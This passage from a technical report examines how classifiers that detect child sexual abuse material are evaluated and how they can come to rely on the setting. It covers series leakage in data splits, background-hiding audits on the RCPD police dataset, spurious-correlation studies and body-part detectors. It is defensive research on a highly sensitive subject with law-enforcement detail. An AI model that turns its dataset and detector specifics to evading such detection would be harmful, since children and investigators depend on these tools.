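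A random split leaves very few series intact. If 80% of the images go into training, a test image from a series of *m* images has at least one relative in the training set with a probability of about

1 − 0.2^(m − 1)

For a series of three this is 96%, and for a series of five it is 99.8%.

A grouped split prevents this by putting each whole series in either the training set or the test set. The effect on a score can be large. The table shows three hypothetical programs and a collection of 20 series of ten images each, where ten series contain only CSAM and the other ten only legal images.

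| What the program can do | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only recognise a series from training and copy its label | 100% | 50% |
| Only judge age and sexual content, with 80% accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Copy the label if it recognises the series, otherwise judge the content | 100% | 80% |

A program that would be useless on a new case gets a perfect score under the random split. The random split also hides that the program in the last row is no better on new material than the one in the middle row. Leakage distorts the score less if a series contains both CSAM and legal images, as some of Vitorino's photo sets do, because recognising the series then isn't enough to determine the label. But two nearly identical pictures in the series would still usually have the same label.

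RCPD contains several images of at least some people. When an officer inspected the ensemble's age features, pictures of the same individual often appeared together. Ernesto and colleagues balanced their fixed split by the CSAM label but do not mention grouping images by person, room or series. They gave the split to the police for later teams to use, so any leakage in it would also affect future comparisons.

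The officer's remark does not show how much leakage raised the ensemble's score of 87–90%. One reason to think that recognising faces had little effect is that the age features, which grouped people most noticeably, predicted the label only slightly better than chance on their own. If the decision trees had been copying labels from other pictures of the same person, these features should have scored better. The effect of recognising rooms is harder to rule out, because the scene features and the general-purpose network DINO could represent a particular bedroom even when no face is visible.

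Leakage could also distort comparisons between studies that use RCPD. The 2018 detector was not trained on any RCPD images, so it could not have learned any of the series. The few-shot network that Coelho and colleagues tested received only five CSAM reference images at a time. If a test image came from a series of ten, those five would have included another image from that series only about 5% of the time. The ensemble was trained on most of the collection, so some of its lead over the earlier systems may come from training on images from the same series as the test images.

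Series also make the error margins too small. The ensemble's test set has 428 images, which gives a margin of about three points if they are treated as independent. If the images came in series of five, and the correctness of predictions within a series had a correlation of 0.5, the set would be equivalent to only about 143 independent images (428 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). The margin would grow by a factor of the square root of three, to about five points.

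The Polish team, Gutfeter and colleagues, did more to prevent leakage. They used a preliminary version of their classifier to turn each image into a list of numbers, looked for pairs with similar lists and excluded the near duplicates. Many of these showed the same person in different clothes, or were frames from one video or collage. However, they did not group the remaining images by person for training and validation. Because the preliminary classifier was trained to recognise sexual content, this method may also have missed pairs that showed the same room but differed in what the person was doing.

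### Training on thirteen Australian cases

The natural remedy for case-specific learning is to train on several cases and test on another. Janis Toms Dalins did this with the Australian Federal Police and described the work in a 2018 journal article with four co-authors and, in more detail, in a chapter of Dalins (2019), *Sustaining Future Digital Forensics Through Intelligent Automation*. The training images came from 13 cases, most of them from offices in Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. The test images came from a separate case that became available about three months later.

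The classifier has three stages. OpenNSFW first detects pornography, a second network detects whether a child is present, and a third assigns one of six categories from the scale that Australian investigators use. Five of these categories describe kinds of CSAM, and the sixth covers legal images that typically belong to a series containing CSAM.

In the thesis, Dalins criticises a 2016 study by Caetano and others for relying on a single hard drive from one case. Dalins argues that a classifier trained that way could fit one offender's preferences, or the clothes and objects of one period. Using 13 cases from several cities reduces this risk.

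The validation images, which guided the training, came from the same 13 cases. Dalins computed an MD5 hash for every file and set aside those whose hash began with "e", about one in sixteen. This is effectively a random choice, so it splits series between the training and validation sets. Even a validation image with only one related image had that image in the training set about 94% of the time. Dalins also used the hashes to remove exact copies, but this did not remove resized or recompressed ones. Dalins considered the remaining risk acceptable because the collection was so large, but a larger collection does not reduce the risk if the series in it are also larger.

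The network that looked for a child and the one that assigned a category both seemed to perform well on the validation images. But Dalins concludes that the classifier struggled with most of the categories, mainly because they depend on abstract ideas such as sadism. That explanation is plausible, but abstract categories should have caused trouble on the validation images too, so features specific to the 13 cases may also have contributed. Comparing scores on validation images from a grouped split with scores on the new case would help to separate the two explanations.

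Images from separate cases can still belong to the same series, because offenders exchange files. Dalins notes that two suspects may have belonged to the same sharing group. A test across cases should therefore also exclude people and rooms that appear in the training images.

The new case had the same difference in source. It contained no adult pornography, so the police collected some from Tumblr accounts, and they used ImageNet photographs to stand in for innocent files. Separating CSAM from these images therefore also meant separating seized files from web files. Dalins worried about such "accidental features", including a colour palette common to the training and validation images, but could not browse the images to look for them. To protect staff, the team directly viewed fewer than 50 offensive images for the experiments in about a year.

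Dalins used occlusion maps, which work like the sliding patch in the bone-age study, to check what the networks had learned. These maps can reveal dependence on a bed or a face, but they are poorly suited to detecting dependence on a colour palette, because covering one patch leaves the same colours in the rest of the image.

The Australian labels already include a category for legal images from CSAM series, which allows a more direct check. These images should often show the same person and room as the CSAM in their series, and come from the same camera. A classifier that relied on any of those three would have trouble telling the legal images from the CSAM, but its score at separating CSAM from ImageNet photographs would hardly drop.

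## Testing and reducing reliance on the setting

Police staff drew boxes around the people in RCPD's images, which allows another direct check. A program can hide the people, or everything around them, and measure how a classifier's scores change. Unlike counting cues or training new models on them, this check changes the input to a finished classifier, so it can give evidence that the classifier relies on the setting.

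### An audit of RCPD that returns only totals

Researchers would send the police a script along with the classifier, as the access protocol already allows. For each of the roughly 1,630 RCPD images that show people, the script would:

1. make three altered copies in memory, one with the background painted light grey, one with the people painted dark grey and one with both;
2. run the classifier on the original and the copies, then delete the copies;
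3. calculate how well the scores for each version separate CSAM from the other images;
4. return only those results, the number of images and the number whose predicted label changed.

The copy with both the people and the setting hidden still shows dark rectangles on a light field. Testing the classifier on this copy measures how far the number, size and position of the people predict the label.

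The AUC, the ranking measure from the X-ray studies, suits this comparison better than balanced accuracy. Grey areas might lower every score, so that the classifier no longer flags anything, even though it still ranks CSAM above other images. The results for one classifier might look like this, with invented numbers:

| AUC | People visible | People hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background visible | 0.92 | 0.75 |
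| Background hidden | 0.88 | 0.56 |

This classifier ranks the images well from the people alone. With the people hidden it still scores 0.75, well above the 0.56 it gets from the rectangles, so something outside the boxes also affects its output. Other classifiers could have the same 0.92 on the original images and very different results on the copies. These numbers are also invented:

| Neither hidden | Background hidden | People hidden | Both hidden | Likely reading |
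|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.56 | The people determine the ranking |
| 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.56 | The setting largely determines the ranking |
| 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 | Either the people or the setting is enough |
| 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | The classifier needs both together, or the grey areas confuse it |

A classifier that scores well with the background hidden can still be misled by the background when it is visible. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. The network learned to recognise the birds, and its accuracy on plain grey backgrounds was 94% for the harder type of bird. On test pictures with the background visible, its accuracy was 38.4% for the worst combination of bird and background.

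The copies with the people hidden are therefore more important. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If CSAM classifiers behave similarly, these copies can be used to estimate how much the setting contributes to each score.

A classifier could have a low AUC on background-only images even if it reacts strongly to bedrooms, because that reaction would not help the ranking if bedrooms were equally common among RCPD's CSAM and its other images. A high AUC might come from camera traces in the background instead of the room. Resizing and recompressing every image in the same way before the test would remove some of those traces.

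The boxes also miss parts of some people. According to Laranjeira and colleagues, the officers who labelled RCPD tried to keep boxes from overlapping, so they left out some arms and legs, and parts of the torso where bodies overlapped. These parts would stay visible after the boxes were painted over and could raise the score. The script could repeat the test with larger boxes. If the score dropped sharply as soon as the boxes covered the limbs, the limbs had probably raised it. Larger boxes also cover more of the room, however, so the police should return the results for several sizes.

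The script should compare CSAM separately with adult pornography and with other images of children, because a single score for all negatives could hide a difference between them. For RCPD's CSAM and adult pornography, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.03 if the images were independent, and a larger one if many came from the same series.

### Whether the grey areas cause the change

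Ordinary photographs do not contain large grey rectangles, so a classifier may respond to the rectangle itself. A drop in its score would then be weak evidence that it had relied on the room. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem in *Noise or Signal*, a study of ImageNet classifiers. They sorted images into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and cut out the objects. They pasted some objects onto a background from another image of the same class and others onto a background from a randomly chosen class. Both kinds of image have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background.

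The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes. Random guessing would be 11% accurate.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Originals | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
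| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks lose similar amounts between the original images and the random backgrounds, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but the change of background class accounts for much less of the first network's loss. That network loses 13.9 points when the object is pasted onto a background from the right class. Changing the background's class lowers its score by only 6.0 more points, against 14.3 for the second network, a more than twofold difference that the researchers would have missed without the same-class control.

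The outline of a hidden object can also give information. A network trained only on objects against a black background scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, apparently because the object's size was still detectable. RCPD's copies with both parts hidden would measure this effect.

The police should not use the pasting method with CSAM, because putting a person from an abuse image into another scene creates a new abuse image. They also should not let a generative program fill in the hidden areas. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs because one that has learned what usually appears in a scene might, for example, fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. With abuse images, it might draw another person.

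As a safer control, the script could hide a piece of background as large as the person and leave the person visible. This would show how much a grey rectangle disrupts the classifier wherever it is placed. The script could also use different fills, such as a blur or a repeated strip of the surrounding wall. If the result changed greatly with the fill, the researchers should not attribute it to the setting.

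### Legal photographs matched by room and quality

The audit can't show how often a classifier would flag innocent photographs, because RCPD contains few of them. Researchers can measure this on legal images, which they can also inspect. Photographs of empty bedrooms would test whether a classifier responds to the setting alone, as the photographs of feeders without hummingbirds did for Neuhaus and colleagues. If a classifier flags empty bedrooms more often than empty kitchens, no feature of a person can explain the difference.

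Most false alarms will probably involve people, so the test also needs hard negatives in which the same kinds of people appear in different rooms. The next table gives invented false-alarm rates for one classifier:

| People in the photograph | Bedroom | Kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 2% | 1% |
| Clothed adult | 4% | 2% |
| Clothed child | 12% | 6% |

With equal numbers in each cell, the overall rate is 4.5%, but the rate for children in bedrooms is 12%. The rate is twice as high in bedrooms, whoever is present, and three times as high for children as for adults in either room. The test on police images by Coelho and colleagues could not separate these two effects. Researchers would still have to match posture, because people lie down more often in bedrooms.

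The groups should also match in image quality, or the test should include each photograph at several qualities. In *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) did something similar with OpenNSFW, the pornography detector that the 2018 program for RCPD also uses. They shrank 6,000 legal images to as little as a quarter of their original size before testing the detector, which was 74% accurate on the originals and 75% accurate on the smallest copies. This is some evidence that OpenNSFW does not depend much on resolution, although accuracy could have risen for some groups of images and fallen for others. The test set included harmless pictures with a lot of bare skin, but the researchers did not publish a separate false-alarm rate for them.

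Existing collections could supply some of the photographs. COCO labels both people and beds, so Gutfeter et al. could quantify their observation about beds by comparing false-alarm rates on photographs of people with and without a bed. The public dataset Pornography-2K includes difficult harmless images, among them beaches, young children and contact sports. Researchers who need more photographs of children should source them carefully. Laranjeira and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset of about 24,000 images of minors, gathered partly through search engines, for disregarding ethical standards on children's biometric data.

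Each group needs enough images. If a classifier raises no false alarms in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true false alarm rate is about three divided by the number of images, so after 300 photographs the rate could still be as high as 1%. In the earlier example of public uploads, the rate had to be as low as one in 110,000 for half of the flags to be correct. Confirming that rate would take about 330,000 photographs with no false alarms.

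### OSCAR: comparing a classifier with one that predicts the cue

The tests above require researchers to choose what to hide or match. OSCAR, a statistical audit of heat maps proposed by Achara and colleagues, searches for the relevant image regions automatically. It needs three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected cue. In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces and the suspected cue was gender.

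The software makes heat maps for all three networks, divides the pictures into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It takes the median rank of each region over all pictures. It then removes from the audited network's ranking whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and does the same for the network that predicts the cue. The result is the correlation between the two remainders:

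ρ = corr(e_audited, e_cue)

A high value means that the audited network looks at the same places as the gender network, beyond what recognising hair requires.

In the skewed training data, only 50 of 10,000 faces went against the link between blond hair and women. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 network, and it fell and then became negative as the researchers added exceptions to the training data. They could recover gender almost equally well from the internal features of the skewed network (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (AUC 0.972). A network's features can therefore contain a cue that has little influence on its answers.

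Achara and colleagues then used the results to reduce the weight of suspicious regions. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that the network classified least accurately, rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. For a second type of network it rose only from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, where the suspected cue was the patient's sex, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell slightly for the other.

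OSCAR would be hard to use on RCPD. It relies on the same region meaning roughly the same thing in every picture, as in cropped faces or X-rays, whereas a bed can be anywhere in a photograph. It also needs a label for the suspected cue, and RCPD has no room labels. The police would have to add them and then find enough CSAM from unusual settings to train a balanced network. OSCAR also shares the weaknesses of the heat maps it starts from.

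### Balancing the negatives

If home settings are more common in the CSAM than in the other training images (the negatives), the simplest remedy is to change the mix of negatives. Suppose 800 of 1,000 CSAM images and 200 of 1,000 negatives show a home. A developer could add 3,000 legal photographs taken in homes, so that 80% of the negatives also show one and the setting no longer predicts the label. Deleting 750 of the 800 negatives taken elsewhere would have the same effect but leave only 250 negatives.

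Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects placed on random backgrounds. On test images with random backgrounds, its accuracy was 17.3 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on the original images. When shown only backgrounds, it scored about 15%, close to guessing. It did slightly worse on ordinary images, where the background is a useful clue. Adding more ordinary training images did not noticeably reduce dependence on the background, so the size of a police collection does not by itself keep a classifier from relying on the setting.

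Deleting images is riskier than adding them. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on small subsets of datasets with known shortcuts. They measured the bias in each subset as the largest value of P(cue | label) / P(cue). In the example above, this value is 1.6 before balancing, because 80% of CSAM images but only 50% of all images show a home. Balancing lowers it to 1. Selection methods that lowered the bias did not reliably produce more robust classifiers. Classifiers trained on very small subsets could also have high average accuracy even though their accuracy for the worst group fell substantially.

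Photographs from the web would bring back the problem of image source, but legal pictures from the same seized drives would avoid it. Balancing for several cues at once also requires many images. Four kinds of room, two levels of quality and three kinds of people make 24 combinations, so RCPD's 1,302 negatives would average only 54 for each.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer assigns weights to the features that the earlier layers compute. If those features already describe both the people and the room, a developer may only need to change those weights. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the trained network but replace its last layer with a new one, trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. They repeat this with ten random balanced datasets and average the weights.

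| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Faces, blond or not | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

These results roughly match those of a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels. The averages fall because most test images follow the usual pattern, where the shortcut helps.

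The police could similarly retrain the decision trees in the ensemble that Ernesto and colleagues tested on RCPD, using a balanced set and leaving the seven models unchanged. They would first need to label the room shown in each image. The smallest group would limit the set's size. If a collection had only 20 CSAM images from outside bedrooms, a balanced set of four groups would contain 80 images.

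The method can also move errors from one group to another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied it to photographs of skin lesions, where a visible patch was the misleading cue. Accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy for benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. The new layer may simply have become more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when no patch was visible. With a similar change, a CSAM classifier would detect more CSAM from unusual places but also raise more false alarms there, so the police should measure detection and false-alarm rates for every group.

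New weights can't help if the features don't separate the people from the room. The room classifiers seem to recognise a child's room partly by the child, so their features may mix the two. In experiments with artificial images, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the relevant feature, except when the shortcut was perfectly predictive and much simpler. A collection in which all CSAM comes from the police and everything else from the web may come close to that exception.

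Neuhaus and colleagues offer a correction without any retraining, called SpuFix. Once a person has identified a component of a class score as spurious, such as the one for bird feeders, the software subtracts it whenever it raises the score:

corrected score = score − Σ max(component, 0)

This made ImageNet classifiers rely less on such cues, with a negligible effect on accuracy. With a police collection, an officer would have to look at the training images to identify the components. Legal photographs that strongly activate a component might provide the same information.

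### Detecting people, poses and body parts

A more thorough change is to stop relying on one network to judge the whole image. In 2026, Laranjeira and colleagues studied detectors that locate people, their poses and parts of their bodies. A later system could combine the detectors' outputs and explain why it flagged an image in terms an investigator can check. The team tested only these components and did not build a CSAM classifier.

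They first created a legal dataset, the Body-Keypoint-Part Dataset (BKPD), with 1,985 images. Of these, 983 are everyday photographs of women, men, girls and boys from Open Images. The rest are adult pornography from the dataset in *Pornographic content classification using deep-learning* (Tabone, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021). BKPD marks 3,424 people and each person's visible body points, head, chest, hip and hands. At least two members of the team labelled and checked every image. They marked the chest and hip even when clothing covered them, so that the detectors would not equate sexual content with nudity.

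The team built two methods on YOLO-Pose, an existing network that finds people and their body points together:

- BKP-Association detects people and body parts separately. It then assigns each part to the person whose matching body points are nearest, such as a hand to the nearest wrist.
- YOLO-BKP predicts the parts together with the person they belong to, so it needs no separate matching step.

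On everyday photographs from COCO, YOLO-BKP assigned 97.6% of the left hands it had correctly detected to the right person, compared with 93.7% for BKP-Association, but its boxes were less exact. On BKPD, YOLO-BKP found 72.6% of the hips in pornographic images when trained on both halves of the dataset, but only 45.4% when trained on everyday photographs alone. The same change in training reduced recall for heads only from 94.2% to 92.3%.

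An officer then ran both methods on RCPD. The usual score for a box is its overlap with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. This was unfair to the detectors, because they try to include whole bodies and RCPD's boxes leave out some limbs. The team therefore also calculated the share of RCPD's box that the detector's box covered. In images of one person, both methods covered at least 75% of the box for at least 97.5% of people, in CSAM and in the other categories. In images of two or more people, they reached that level for about 83% of people in CSAM, 88–89% in adult pornography and 93–94% in other images.

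The next table gives YOLO-BKP's recall for body parts. A part counts as found if the detector covered at least half of RCPD's box. RCPD marks only faces and nude body parts, so the team compared RCPD's face boxes with detected heads, its breast boxes with chests and its genital boxes with hips.

| Body part | CSAM, one person | CSAM, two or more | Adult pornography, one person | Adult pornography, two or more |
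|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Chest | 84.4% | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| Hip | 88.0% | 63.5% | 91.0% | 81.2% |

BKP-Association did slightly better on heads in CSAM images of one person. It found fewer chests and hips in all four columns, except for a tie on chests. The researchers examined the missed hips using drawings of the detected skeletons, without seeing the photographs. Of the 82 missed hips, 73 belonged to people labelled male, so an overall recall figure would hide a large difference between groups.

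These figures overstate the detectors' performance. The measure favours detectors that draw large boxes, as YOLO-BKP does, because a box around the entire picture would cover every correct box completely. The team also tested detection of each body part only on images in which RCPD marks that part, so the results do not include false alarms on images without it.

Passing only boxes and body points to the final classifier would keep it from seeing a bed or a wallpaper pattern, but other shortcuts would remain. In RCPD, 6 of the 79 males over 13 in CSAM images are marked as having a visible face, compared with 75 of the 82 in adult pornography. A classifier trained on the detections could learn to treat a male without a visible face as a sign of CSAM, which reflects how these pictures are framed rather than whether they show a child. The detectors also receive the whole photograph, so the setting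 could affect what they find. Running the hidden-background audit on the detectors would test this.

Some practical systems already combine separate detectors. Al-Nabki and colleagues describe a police tool from the European project 4NSEEK that calculates a score between 0 and 9 using the file name, the estimated age, detected intimate body parts and the output of a pornography detector. The pornography detector, OpenNSFW, takes the whole photograph as input, so the room can still affect the total score.

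### From adult bodies to abuse

Developers usually train detectors of intimate body parts on images of adults, because those images are legal. Tabone and colleagues trained theirs this way and presented it as a proof of concept before approaching the police. Laranjeira and colleagues report that when such a detector was applied to CSAM, its recall for one class of body part was 91% for adults and below 65% for children. Removing the background can't fix this, because the error concerns the people themselves. A developer who replaced a whole-image classifier with this detector might reduce reliance on the room but find less CSAM.

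Detecting an intimate body part is also not enough to determine whether an image shows abuse. Many of the neutral images that Gutfeter et al. used contain nudity or soft erotica. Forensic experts also say that CSAM need not show nudity, and that clothing can contribute to its sexual character. A system that required nudity would miss CSAM without it, and testing on RCPD would not reveal this problem because RCPD's labelling rule also requires nudity.
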